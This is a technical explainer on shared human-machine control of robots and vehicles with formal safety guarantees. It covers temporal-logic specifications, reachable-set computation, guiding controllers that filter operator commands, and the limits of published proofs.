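# Shared human-machine control with formal safety guarantees

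## The problem and the logic needed to state it

In shared control, a person and an automatic controller steer the same machine, such as a wheelchair or a remotely driven car. The person, called the operator, gives commands while the machine runs. The guiding controller receives each command and sends a checked one on to the machine. Engineers who want a formal guarantee first write a specification, a temporal logic formula for what the machine must always avoid and must eventually do. They then try to prove that the machine satisfies the specification even when the operator makes mistakes. Most of this work comes from robotics and control theory, and its central papers date from 2018 to 2020.

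### A car, two bays and a bad command

*Reachability-based Human-in-the-Loop Control with Uncertain Specifications* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) uses an example small enough to follow by hand. A driver at a desk with a steering wheel and pedals parks a distant car using the view from its camera. The lot has a narrow bay, P1, a broad bay, P2, and four obstacles, O1 to O4. The driver may take either bay and need not say which. Some commands would cause a collision, and a driver who sees only the camera picture may well give one. *Steer with Me* (2020), a study of remotely driven road vehicles, simulates this kind of mistake. The driver misjudges the distance to a row of four parked cars, holds the wheel straight and comes too close to the third.

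The loop runs every 0.2 seconds:

1. Sensors measure the car's state xₖ, its position at step k, and send it to the guiding controller.
2. The operator, going by the camera picture, gives a command.
3. The guiding controller checks whether that command keeps at least one of the two parking tasks achievable. If it does, the command goes through untouched. If not, the guiding controller puts another in its place.
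4. The car carries out the resulting command uₖ, a disturbance wₖ nudges it, and it arrives in the new state xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where f is the model of how the car moves.

A state is a list of numbers that describes the machine well enough to predict its next move. Two coordinates are enough here. A command is a velocity along each axis, between −0.3 and 0.3. (Gao and colleagues call their model a double integrator, the usual name for a machine steered by acceleration, but the command they define is a velocity.) The disturbance is whatever the model leaves out, such as wheel slip. The guiding controller is not given its value in advance, only that it stays between −0.01 and 0.01 along each axis. In metres and seconds, a full-speed command moves the car 6 centimetres per step, and the disturbance shifts it by at most 1 centimetre.

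Gao and colleagues call a specification robustly feasible from a state if some rule for choosing commands satisfies it under every sequence of disturbances within those bounds. A gust that pushes the car 2 centimetres exceeds the bounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The allowed command set contains the commands that keep the specification robustly feasible. Computing it requires finding reachable sets, from which the car can get to a target, and invariant sets, in which it can stay.

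### Reading a parking formula

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false of a single state. In the parking lot each one marks a region. Proposition p₁ means "the car is in the lot", p₂ to p₅ mean that it is on one of the four obstacles, p₆ and p₇ that it is in bay P1 or P2, and p₈ and p₉ that it is in a target zone, T1 or T2, that goes with the bay. The ordinary connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) join them. Four temporal operators then speak about the whole infinite sequence of states:

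| Operator | Symbol | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| next | ○φ | φ holds at the next step |
| until | φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that |
| eventually | ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |

Only "next" and "until" are basic temporal operators. "Eventually φ" abbreviates "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never holds. Many authors write X, F and G for ○, ◇ and □, as does the survey *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024).

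The specification for the narrow bay is

φ₁ = □p₁ ∧ □(¬p₂ ∧ ¬p₃ ∧ ¬p₄ ∧ ¬p₅) ∧ ◇□p₆ ∧ ◇p₈

The formula requires that the car always stay in the lot, never be on any of the four obstacles, be in bay P1 permanently from some moment on, and be in the target zone T1 at some moment. ◇□p₆ means that the car eventually stays in the bay, while □◇p₆ would mean only that it keeps coming back. Gao and colleagues read the last clause as something that happens after the car has entered the bay, but the formula allows a visit to T1 at any time. Fixing the order would require ◇(□p₆ ∧ ◇p₈).

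A second formula, φ₂, describes the broad bay by replacing p₆ and p₈ with p₇ and p₉. The driver has to satisfy one of the two formulas. A command needs correcting only if it makes both impossible to satisfy.

LTL does not measure elapsed time. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car satisfies φ₁ even if it parks next week. Yin and colleagues describe the usual remedies, metric and signal temporal logic, which attach time intervals to the operators. For example, F with the subscript [4,5] means "between 4 and 5 time units from now".

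### What can be broken and what can only be delayed

Staying in the lot and off the obstacles are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Getting into the bay is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact using the finite beginnings of an infinite run. If a run violates a safety property, it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair, such as one in which the car hits O3. With a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it, so a car that has circled the lot for an hour has not yet violated ◇p₈.

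That definition allows the continuation to be any sequence of states, including sequences that no car could drive. A real car can get stuck in a spot from which it can reach neither bay. It can then no longer complete the task, although by the definition it has not yet violated ◇p₈. A guiding controller therefore has to combine the formula with a model of how the machine moves.

"Until" is neither a pure safety property nor a pure liveness property. "Wait in the lane until the gate opens" contains a safety part (do not leave the lane before the gate opens) and a liveness part (the gate does open). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P splits this way. Its safety part consists of all runs whose every finite beginning can be continued into P. Its liveness part consists of P together with all runs outside the safety part. The two sets overlap in exactly P. The second set is a liveness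 property because every finite beginning either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside the safety part, and both kinds of continuation belong to the set.

Safety and liveness also require different proofs. Engineers prove safety with an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. To prove liveness, they need a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of steps left to the bay. Refusing bad commands can ensure safety, but it cannot ensure that the car gets parked.

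### Keeping track of progress

To act on a formula while the machine runs, a controller needs some memory of what has already happened. An automaton, a small graph whose arrows carry conditions, provides this memory by following one arrow for each state of the machine. The shortened task "always safe, and eventually in T1" needs only two nodes, "waiting" and "done". From "waiting", a safe state outside T1 leads back to "waiting", and a safe state inside T1 leads to "done". From "done", every safe state leads back to "done". Neither node has an arrow for an unsafe state.

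This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts any run that visits marked nodes (here "done") infinitely often. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1986) match the missing arrow to the bad thing that a safety property forbids, and arrival at a marked node to the good thing that a liveness property requires.

The full parking formula includes ◇□p₆, "eventually in the bay for good". A Büchi automaton can recognise this only if it is nondeterministic, because no finite part of a run shows that the car has entered the bay for the last time. A deterministic Rabin automaton can recognise it. A Rabin automaton has pairs of node sets and accepts a run if, for some pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. For the bay, the first set contains the nodes where the car is outside, and the second contains those where it is inside.

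Planners then combine the two descriptions into a product, whose states pair a position of the machine with a node of the automaton. Two cars at the same position are in different product states if one has visited T1 and the other has not. Gao and colleagues record how far the car has come along a chain of regions instead of using an automaton.

### Hard and soft requirements

A robot sometimes cannot complete its whole task. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas, 2018) considers a robot in a partly known office building, where a blocked corridor may make some of its duties impossible. The paper divides the specification into a hard part, which the robot may never break, a soft part, which it may break, and temporary tasks that the operator adds during the run. The planner gives any move that breaks the hard part an infinite cost.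 For the soft part, it counts the propositions by which a region differs from what the automaton would accept and multiplies that count by a weight β. A large β makes the robot take long detours to avoid breaking the soft part.

The designer chooses whether a requirement is hard or soft, but its logical form determines whether it is a safety or a liveness property. A hard requirement is therefore not always a safety property. For example, Guo and colleagues list "visit the charging station infinitely often", a liveness property, among the hard requirements. In one of their simulations, the soft task is to stay out of a certain corridor, which has the form of a safety property.

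### Switching, blending and filtering

Designers have combined human and machine commands in three main ways.

Under switching, one party at a time has full control. Fu and Topcu (2014), in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, give the example of a robot arm clearing a table. By itself, the arm picks up a small object with probability 85% and a large one with probability 50%. When an operator controls it, these probabilities rise to 95% and 75%, but paying attention takes effort, and the operator can take over only while attentive. The policy balances the chance of satisfying an LTL formula against that effort. When a driver is following another car, the supervisor in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) leaves the driver alone, gives advice, or overrides by braking. *Principled Authority Switching for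 Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reverses these roles, with the machine running on its own and the person able to override it.

The weak point is the transfer of control between human and machine. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, wrongly believes that the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. If grabbing the wheel transfers full control, the startled driver takes over a car that was safe under automation. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) adds that frequent transfers annoy people and degrade performance, and describes blending as the dominant approach today.

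Blending mixes the two commands: u = (1 − α) · u_operator + α · u_machine, with α between 0 and 1. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* that switching is the special case in which α is always 0 or 1. Some commands, such as "up" and "right" on a grid, can't be averaged, so Cubuktepe and colleagues blend the probabilities with which each party would choose a command.

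Averaging two safe commands can also produce an unsafe one. Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, the operator steers left and the machine steers right. Either command would avoid the obstacle, but their average leads into it. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot-arm controller designed to address this failure. The controller blends the commands first and then checks the result against a hard constraint. Many earlier systems only added a penalty for coming near obstacles, which other terms in the optimisation can outweigh.

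That last check is a filter, as is the guiding controller in the parking lot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a safety filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces unsafe ones, so the operator's command changes only when necessary. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a humanoid robot that works a wall switch next to an identical one. The filter keeps the robot's tool 5 centimetres away from the wrong switch and alters the operator's command as little as possible. If the operator keeps pushing at that boundary, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits for a fresh authorisation.

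*Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classifies methods differently, into switching, direct blending and "indirect blending", in which the shared command is the solution of an optimisation problem. A filter that searches for the nearest permitted command would count as indirect blending. It still deserves its own name because, unlike a blend with a fixed α, it leaves the operator's safe commands unchanged.

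A characteristic failure of filters is to stop the driver from reaching the goal. The 2016 comparison describes a car that has to merge into heavy traffic under linear blending with a collision guard. The automation finds no route it considers safe, so the guard overrides the driver every time and the car stays where it is. In terms of the parking formula, the car satisfies the □ clauses but never the ◇ clauses.

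### From navigation to temporal logic

The idea of guaranteeing safety while a person interferes predates its formulation in temporal logic. In *Mixed initiative control of autonomous vehicles*, Loizou and Kumar (2007) started from navigation functions, which assign a height to each point on the map, lowest at the goal and high around obstacles, so that a robot moving downhill reaches the goal safely. They added the operator's input to this motion in a way that preserved the safety proof. The robot also reaches the goal if the operator eventually stops giving commands, a condition that Chipalkatty, Droge and Egerstedt state explicitly in *Less Is More*. The controller in *Less Is More* instead looks for commands that are close to the operator's predicted ones and still bring the system to a target set. The paper also describes a smart wheelchair that adjusted its user's commands to avoid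 obstacles and could, by doing so, keep the user from ever reaching the destination.

All of these tasks amount to "reach this place and hit nothing". Fu and Topcu, among others, introduced temporal logic through switching, where the operator and the machine took turns over abstract actions. In 2018, Guo and colleagues combined temporal logic with the additive controller of Loizou and Kumar. Their robot avoids obstacles and any region from which it could no longer complete the hard part of its LTL task. Two years later, Gao and colleagues no longer used the machine's own plan as the starting point and let the operator drive freely within the allowed command sets.

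These schemes and their successors differ in what they correct, which goal they correct towards, and who decides. Suppose the driver steers at O2 while both bays are still open. The scheme of Guo and colleagues would shrink the driver's input near the danger, and that of Gao and colleagues would replace it with an allowed command. The best replacement may depend on whether the driver is heading to P1 or P2, so the guiding controller needs a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the driver's possible goals. The driver chooses the bay, but only from the options the engineers wrote down. For example, the driver cannot choose to leave the lot and park in the street, because □p₁ forbids it.

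## Computing which commands are allowed

Control engineers find the allowed commands by working backwards from the bay. They find the states from which the car is sure to enter the bay in one step, then the states from which it is sure to enter those, and so on until they find no new states.

A cart on a straight track illustrates the computation. Its position changes from x to x' = x + u + w, where u is the operator's command and w is a disturbance. The command lies between −0.1 and 1, so the cart can move forward much faster than backward. The disturbance lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The cart must stay on the track, [0, 9], and eventually settle permanently in bay A, [4, 5], or bay B, [8, 9].

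### Working backwards from the bay

For a set X of states, the one-step backward reachable set BR(X) contains every state from which some single command puts the machine in X under every disturbance:

BR(X) = {x : there is a u in U such that f(x, u, w) is in X for all w in W}

Here U is the set of possible commands and W is the set of possible disturbances. To land in bay A despite any gust, the cart needs x + u to be between 4.1 and 4.9. Since u is between −0.1 and 1, x can be from 3.1 to 5, so BR([4, 5]) = [3.1, 5]. Against the worst gust, the cart can move forward 0.9 per step but can't move backwards.

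The reachable set R(Ω₁, Ω₂) contains the states from which the machine can get to Ω₂ and stay in Ω₁ on the way. In their parking paper, Gao and colleagues compute it by repeating the backward step:

R₀ = Ω₂, Rₙ = BR(Rₙ₋₁) ∩ Ω₁

The reachable set is the union of all the Rₙ. For bay A the sequence is [4, 5], [3.1, 5], [2.2, 5], [1.3, 5], [0.4, 5] and [0, 5], where it stops growing. For bay B the sequence takes nine steps to cover the whole track, [0, 9].

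The largest robust invariant set RI(X) is the largest part of X in which the machine can stay forever. Its recursion shrinks instead of growing:

Q₀ = X, Qₖ₊₁ = BR(Qₖ) ∩ Qₖ

RI(X) is the set of states that belong to every Qₖ. The iteration removes nothing from bay A, because BR([4, 5]) contains [4, 5], and it removes nothing from bay B or the track for the same reason. It would remove all of a bay 0.15 wide at the first pass, because the gusts alone spread the cart's next position over a range of 0.2.

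These recursions assume that the controller measures the new position before it chooses each command. No fixed list of commands could guarantee that the cart gets from 0 to bay B, because nine steps of gusts spread its final position over 1.8 and the bay is only 1 wide.

The recursion for Rₙ also leaves out some states from which the machine is certain to reach its target, because it counts a state only if the machine arrives after the same number of steps under every disturbance. For example, if a gust determines whether a car arrives in one step or two, and the car cannot wait at the target, the recursion omits the car's starting state. *Temporal Logic Trees for Model Checking and Control Synthesis* (Gao, Abate and colleagues, 2020) fixes this by adding the previous set back in at every step of the recursion. The cart can wait in either bay, so both versions give it the same sets.

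### Matching operators to sets

Write S(φ) for the set of states from which φ is robustly feasible. The parking paper matches each temporal operator to one of these computations:

| Formula | Set of states from which it is robustly feasible |
|---|---|
| next φ | equal to BR(S(φ)) |
| φ until ψ | contained in R(S(φ), S(ψ)) |
| eventually φ | equal to R(all states, S(φ)) |
| always φ | equal to RI(S(φ)) |

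For the cart, the task "always on the track, and eventually in bay A for good" gives RI([4, 5]) = [4, 5] and then R([0, 9], [4, 5]) = [0, 5]. The same task with bay B gives [0, 9].

Gao and colleagues omit the proof for lack of space. The equalities for "always" and "eventually" are guaranteed to hold only when φ describes a single state, and nested operators can break them. For example, a robot can wait in a hall or enter a charging room. After one step in the charging room, it must leave for a yard from which it can't return. From the hall it can eventually charge, and it can stay in the hall forever, so the hall belongs to RI(S(◇charge)). But the robot can charge only once, so "always eventually charge" is infeasible.

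With ◇□, the recursion makes the opposite error and leaves out a good state. Suppose a gust may at some moment push a parked car out of its bay, after which the car rolls back in for good. The car ends up in the bay permanently whether or not the gust comes. The recursion excludes this state because the car is not guaranteed ever to reach a state that no gust can disturb. This error takes some freedom from the operator, whereas admitting a bad state, as in the hall, invalidates the guarantee.

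### The control-set algorithm

The parking paper turns each specification into a chain of sets. For the narrow bay P1 the chain has three:

- X₂ is the target zone T1.
- X₁ contains the states in RI(P1) from which the car can reach T1 without leaving RI(P1).
- X₀ contains the states from which the car can reach X₁ without leaving the lot or touching any of the four obstacles.

A counter ℓ records how far along the chain the car has come. It starts at 0 and rises by one when the car enters the next set. If the car is in none of the sets, ℓ drops to −1 and stays there. At each step, the algorithm then computes the allowed command set for that specification:

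1. If ℓ is −1, no command is allowed.
2. If the chain is unfinished, a command is allowed when it keeps the car in the current set Xℓ under every disturbance. After a "next" operator, the car has to land in Xℓ₊₁ instead.
3. If the chain is finished and its last operator is "always", the car has to stay in the last set. After any other operator, every command is allowed.

At x = 4.6 the cart is inside bay A, so for A it has to land in [4, 5]. The strongest forward gust adds 0.1, so the command u must satisfy 4.6 + u + 0.1 ≤ 5, and the allowed commands are [−0.1, 0.3]. For B the cart only has to stay on the track, so the full range [−0.1, 1] is allowed. The guiding controller passes any command that is allowed for at least one bay, so the operator can give any command in that range here. But a command of 1 takes the cart outside bay A, to somewhere between 5.5 and 5.7.

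Past x = 5, the algorithm can no longer guarantee that the cart will reach bay A, because a steady gust of 0.1 exactly cancels full reverse, which is −0.1. In still air, full reverse would slowly bring the cart back into the bay, but ℓ is already −1, so the algorithm has ruled out A for the rest of the run. Similarly, in the parking experiment, the narrow bay P1 became infeasible after 4.6 seconds, when the car was about 1 metre along the x-axis, and only P2 remained.

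The counter also never moves back by one. If the operator reverses out of bay A to x = 3, which B's allowed set permits, ℓ still requires the cart to land in [4, 5] at once. No command can do that, so A's allowed set is empty even though the cart could drive back in. With this counter, every command also becomes allowed once the car has touched T1, because the parking chain ends with "eventually in T1", even though the formula still requires the car to stay in the bay and off the obstacles. In practice the guiding controller ends the run at that moment, so its guarantee covers only the drive up to T1.

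### Why an allowed command always remains

The theorem in the parking paper establishes recursive feasibility, meaning that if the car starts in the first set X₀ of every specification, at least one specification has an allowed command at every later step. The published proof uses the facts that the list of feasible specifications can only get shorter and that the last one never leaves it, but omits the reason two specifications cannot leave in the same step. An induction completes the proof and requires the car to start in X₀ for only one specification.

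The induction hypothesis is that, at step k, the state lies in the current set Xℓ of at least one specification. This holds at the start by assumption.

If the claim holds at step k, that specification has an allowed command. If Xℓ is a reachable set and the car has not yet arrived in Xℓ₊₁, the car is in some Rₙ with n at least 1. By the recursion, some command takes it into Rₙ₋₁ under every disturbance, and that command is allowed because Rₙ₋₁ is part of Xℓ. If Xℓ is an invariant set, an allowed command exists by the definition of an invariant set. For "next", one exists by the definition of BR. At the end of a chain without "always", any command is allowed.

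The claim then also holds at step k + 1. The guiding controller applies either the operator's command, if it belongs to some specification's allowed set, or a replacement taken from one of those sets. The applied command moves the car into that specification's current or next set, and the specification's counter does not drop to −1. That specification therefore remains feasible, although others may become infeasible in the same step, as bay A does when the cart receives the command 1 at x = 4.6.

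The argument never uses a rise in ℓ, so it shows that the bay stays attainable, not that the car arrives.

With exact sets and a single specification, the allowed command set is also least restrictive, because after any command outside it, some disturbance could bring the machine to a state from which nobody can guarantee the specification. Many practical methods compute a smaller set, and Gao and colleagues note that such inner approximations also work in their algorithm. The smaller set must still support the induction. For example, the interval [4, 4.15] lies inside bay A but fails this requirement because the cart cannot stay in it.

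### Value functions for cars that steer

A real car cannot move sideways, and its reachable sets are curved shapes in several dimensions. In *Human-Centered Design for Safe Teleoperation of Connected Vehicles*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues describe a remotely driven car by its two position coordinates, its heading θ and its speed v. The operator commands the steering angle δ and the acceleration a. The heading changes at the rate v tan δ / L, where L is the distance between the axles.

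They compute the sets by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method named after the partial differential equation it solves. It represents a set by a function V of the state that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The computation starts from such a function for the target and runs time backwards. As it does so, V changes at the rate

max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)

where ∇V is the gradient of V. The maximum stands for the best command and the minimum for the worst disturbance. A second function, positive only in the permitted region, caps V from above, so V is negative wherever the car would have to leave that region. Once V has settled, the states with V ≥ 0 form the reachable set. If the target and the permitted region are the same set, the result is its largest invariant set.

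V also yields the allowed commands. A command is allowed if V, extrapolated over a short time δt, stays at or above zero under the worst disturbance:

V(x) + δt · min over w of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, w) ≥ 0

For the cart, this condition gives the same limit as before. Near the right-hand edge of bay A, with V = 5 − x (whose gradient is −1) and δt = 1, the condition at x = 4.6 is 0.4 − (u + 0.1) ≥ 0, or u ≤ 0.3. Jiang and colleagues print a minus sign before the second term, but that would allow every command at 4.6, so it looks like a slip. For a car, the straight-line extrapolation is only approximate, but a short δt keeps the error small.

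A later version needs less computation for this check. In *Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues (2024) make the steering angle a fifth state variable and use the steering rate as the command instead. The command then enters the equations linearly, and the condition becomes a + b · u ≤ 0. (In this paper, values are negative inside the set.) On a chart of steering rate against acceleration, the allowed commands lie on one side of a straight line. However, the model has no disturbance, and the formulas cover a fixed horizon. The horizon in the example is 30 seconds, so "always" means "for the next 30 seconds".

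### Trap states in the product automaton

If the map consists of rooms and corridors, a graph search can replace the geometric computation. Guo and colleagues search the product of the map and two automata, one for the hard task and one for the soft task. Any path that breaks the hard task has infinite weight. A trap state is a product state from which every path to an accepting state has infinite weight, and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds these states. A robot in a trap state cannot complete the hard task unless the map changes.

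In one simulation, the product for 9 rooms and 4 corridors had 312 states and 1,716 transitions, and a laptop built it in 0.2 seconds. The planner's computation time grows with the square of the product's size, so there is time to redo the search when the robot finds a corridor blocked.

The test correctly identifies any state with no path to an accepting state as a trap, but it can miss other traps, because a Büchi automaton requires the run to visit accepting states infinitely often. The hall with the one-way charging room passes the test because a path leads to the charger, but the robot can never use the charger twice, so the hall is a trap. A sound test would check for a path to an accepting state that lies on a loop. Guo and colleagues already search for such loops when they plan the robot's route, so the fix would be easy.

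The graph also assumes that the robot reaches the next room whenever it tries to. It omits bounded disturbances, which BR handles at every step.

### Two obstacles at once

The table of operators leaves out "and". A machine may be able to meet each of two requirements separately but not both together, so computing one set for each requirement and intersecting them does not always give the correct set for both.

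For example, a robot might roll forward 1 metre per step and be able to shift sideways by at most 1 metre per step. Two steps ahead, two lorries stand end to end across its path. Lorry L covers sideways positions from −3 to 0 metres, and lorry R covers 0 to 3. The robot is at 0. It can avoid L by ending up on the positive side and R by ending up on the negative side, so its position is in both safe sets. It cannot avoid both lorries, because their outer ends are 3 metres away and it can shift at most 2 metres in two steps.

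The conflict between avoiding L and avoiding R is not yet visible in the command sets, because any shift above −1 leaves L avoidable, any shift below 1 leaves R avoidable, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. One step later, avoiding L requires ending above 0 and avoiding R requires ending below 0, so no command avoids both.

The remedy is to treat the lorries as one obstacle and compute a single set. With that set, the robot must already be more than 1 metre from the centre two steps before the lorries. The parking paper likewise removes all four obstacles from the lot before computing X₀, so its parking guarantee avoids the problem. It also states that not every formula has an equivalent chain, because of the Boolean operators.

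The paper on temporal logic trees aims to handle all LTL formulas. In a temporal logic tree, the nodes alternate between operators and sets of states. Each leaf is the set of states where a single proposition holds. Above the leaves, each "until" adds a reachable set, each "always" an invariant set, each "or" a union and each "and" an intersection. At run time, the algorithm replaces each set of states with the commands that keep the machine in it, then combines these commands by the same rules into a single command set at the root.

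Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the intersection weakens the guarantee, since lying in the root set is neither necessary nor sufficient for a control law that satisfies the formula to exist. Their proof of recursive feasibility assumes that a control law satisfying the whole tree exists, and they call checking this "in general a hard problem". Without the check, the algorithm runs until the command set is empty and then reports that no solution exists, which for the robot facing the lorries would be one step before the collision.

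Both of the paper's examples rely on intersections. In the first, the machine has to visit region A or B before its target and reach the target without touching two obstacles. The set for the visit ignores the obstacles, so in principle it admits routes through them, but the runs from three starting points all succeeded. In the second, a vehicle discovers two broken-down cars one after the other, and the algorithm intersects the current set with a new invariant set for each. The two cars are 55 metres apart and the vehicle can stop, so no problems arose in 100 simulated runs. Separate sets are appealing because a new obstacle requires one additional set and everything already computed stays valid. Gao et al. (2024) build on this flexibility with a planner that rewrites the task as the machine learns about its surroundings.

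The teleoperation paper by Jiang and colleagues computes a separate invariant set for each parked car, intersects the resulting command sets and describes the result as least restrictive. As the lorry argument shows, this intersection can allow too many commands, so the claim needs a proof that the sets are compatible. Conflicts are less likely at low parking speeds because braking usually helps avoid every parked car at once.

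Four years later, Jiang and colleagues address this problem, which they call the "leaking corner issue". They prove that the intersection contains every state from which both requirements can be achieved together, and may contain others. They propose a check that runs through the tree and labels each set as exact, too large or too small. A tree passes if its root set is exact or too small. The check is conservative and rejects any "and" that is not under a "not", even where the intersection does no harm. Their parking task avoids the problem because it has the form "by the left-hand lane or by the right-hand lane". The speed limits and road edges are conditions on single states, and intersecting those is always exact. They leave a method for repairing leaking corners to future work.

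This problem is not limited to trees. *Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications* (2025) represents each timed task as a set that changes over time, and warns that a machine able to stay in each set separately may still be unable to stay in their intersection.

"Or" is much kinder. If the machine can guarantee one of two tasks, it can guarantee "one or the other", so the union is always safe to use. With disturbances it can be too small, since a gust may determine which of the two tasks the machine completes. (The parking paper prints this inclusion the wrong way round.)

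Taking the complement handles "not" exactly before a proposition such as "on obstacle O3", but not before a whole task, because a driver who can reach a bay can usually also stay away from it. The tree paper therefore rewrites every formula so that "not" appears only before propositions. The 2024 check takes complements of whole formulas, which limits how far its results for "not" can be trusted.

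### What the computation costs

Nearly all the computation happens before the drive. For a car model with five variables, Jiang and colleagues took 65 seconds to build the tree on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Computing each set of allowed commands then took 18 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for a control loop that runs every 0.2 seconds. Rebuilding the tree during the drive would take too long, so when one lane of the simulated car park became blocked, they removed the branch for that lane and kept the rest.

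The number of state variables makes the computation difficult for larger machines. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 points for the cart, 100 million for a four-variable car and 10 billion for a five-variable one. Gao and colleagues point out, in arguing for trees, that finite graphs built by dividing the state space into cells grow in the same way. Their trees avoid the graph but still need the reachable sets, and both of their examples have only two state variables. For linear models with flat-sided regions, as in the parking paper, the computation can use the inequalities that describe each set instead of a grid.

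Rousseas and Dimarogonas (2026), in *An Operator-based approach to STL*, still call the computation of reachable sets for nonlinear systems "a fundamental open problem". The recent workarounds they list are approximations for linear systems and methods that learn the value function.

In *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, Reed and Lahijanian (2024) study machines whose equations of motion are unknown. They learn the motion from data, divide the state space into cells, and compute upper and lower bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. Then they remove every action whose worst-case risk is too high. The remaining actions define the largest set of safe control laws for that model. Their largest test was a spacecraft with six state variables. The guarantee holds with a stated probability rather than with certainty, and it covers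 only safety properties.

When a task has deadlines, the set of good states changes with time. If the cart has to be in bay A from step 5 to step 7, it must be in [0.4, 5] at step 1, in [1.3, 5] at step 2, and so on until only [4, 5] is left. Yu, Gao and colleagues extended temporal logic trees to handle these changing sets and to account for disturbances. According to Rousseas and Dimarogonas, that method can be overcautious and accepts only formulas of a particular form, while most others, including the 2024 trees, handle little or no nesting of temporal operators. Their approach computes one value function for each basic condition and shifts it in time to fit the formula, so deeper nesting does not require solving the equation again. They have tested it in simulation on a model without disturbances.

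## Weakening the operator's input near forbidden regions

A guiding controller can keep a robot out of trap states without computing a set of allowed commands. In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, the machine drives itself, the operator's command is an addition, and the addition shrinks as the robot nears a forbidden region:

u = u_r + κ · u_h

Here u_r is the machine's command, which takes the robot to the next room in its plan, u_h is the operator's command, and κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Loizou and Kumar used this law earlier for fixed obstacles. Guo and colleagues define the forbidden regions as those where the robot would be in a trap state.

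Even far from danger, where κ is 1, the operator doesn't have sole control, because the robot's velocity is the sum of the machine's command u_r and the operator's command u_h. To make the robot stand still, the operator has to command a velocity equal and opposite to u_r.

### The formula for κ

Let d be the distance from the robot to the nearest forbidden region. The designer chooses a safety distance d_s, within which the operator has no influence, and the width ε of a buffer around it. The weight is

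κ = ρ(d − d_s) / (ρ(d − d_s) + ρ(ε + d_s − d))

where ρ(s) = exp(−1/s) if s is positive and ρ(s) = 0 otherwise. Up to the safety distance the numerator is 0, so κ is 0. Beyond the buffer the second term of the denominator is 0, so κ is 1.

In a buffer 1 metre wide, κ is about 0.065 a quarter of the way out from the inner edge, because ρ(0.25) is about 0.018 and ρ(0.75) about 0.264. It rises to 0.5 halfway out and 0.935 at three quarters. The exponential makes the curve flat at both ends, so the operator's influence fades without a jump.

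The shape of the curve depends on the unit of length. In centimetres, the same buffer is 100 units wide, and κ is 0.493 at a quarter of that width and 0.507 at three quarters. The operator would then keep about half the influence across most of the buffer and lose most of that half in the last centimetre. Dividing the distances by ε before applying ρ would remove this dependence.

### The safety lemma

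Guo and colleagues prove that the robot stays out of the forbidden regions whatever the operator does. They assume that the robot is a single integrator, meaning that its velocity equals the command, so it can stop or change direction instantly. They also assume that at the edge of a forbidden region u_r is perpendicular to the edge and points away from the region. (The lemma has "inwards", which must mean into the permitted space.)

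The proof takes the scalar product of the robot's velocity ẋ with u_r at the edge:

ẋ · u_r = ‖u_r‖² + κ u_h · u_r

At the edge κ is 0, so the operator's term vanishes however large u_h is. The remaining term is positive as long as the machine's command isn't zero, so the robot moves away from the region and never crosses the edge into it.

The method's main attraction is that its proof needs no model of the operator, but κ has to reach exactly 0. Chipalkatty and colleagues describe an earlier controller that weighted the operator's input and an obstacle-avoidance command by their smoothness, effectiveness and safety, and note that it could not guarantee avoiding obstacles.

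The lemma also relies on u_r alone to avoid the regions, so in effect a machine that would avoid them by itself still avoids them when an operator interferes. Navigation functions that have the same value all along an obstacle's edge meet the second assumption, because their steepest descent is then perpendicular to the edge. Because κ is already 0 throughout the safety distance, a weaker condition would be enough, namely that u_r does not lead into the region from within that distance.

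The argument assumes the regions are fixed, but the robot updates its map as it drives. When it finds a corridor blocked, the room it is in may become a trap, and the lemma doesn't cover that case. The lemma also doesn't show that the robot ever finishes its task.

### Driving at room r5

Guo and colleagues tested the law in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a TIAGo service robot in a 100 by 45 metre office. The hard task was to carry objects between certain rooms and never enter room r5. From 1,250 to 1,350 seconds into the run, the operator drove the robot towards r5. The weight κ approached 0, and the robot kept to its plan and stayed out of the room.

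Earlier in the same run, the operator had driven the robot through corridor c4. The controller correctly allowed this because avoiding c4 was part of the soft task only, and κ depends only on the hard task.

The law worked as designed in the test, but this was a single run with one forbidden room. The machine's command came from the standard navigation software in ROS, a widely used robotics framework. Guo and colleagues do not show that this command meets the lemma's condition at the edge of r5.

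### Regions that are forbidden only at certain times

The original κ is far too restrictive when tasks have deadlines. Suppose a robot has to visit a dock by minute 10. If it hasn't, every room is forbidden at minute 11. A controller that measured the distance to all these rooms from the start would set κ to 0 almost everywhere.

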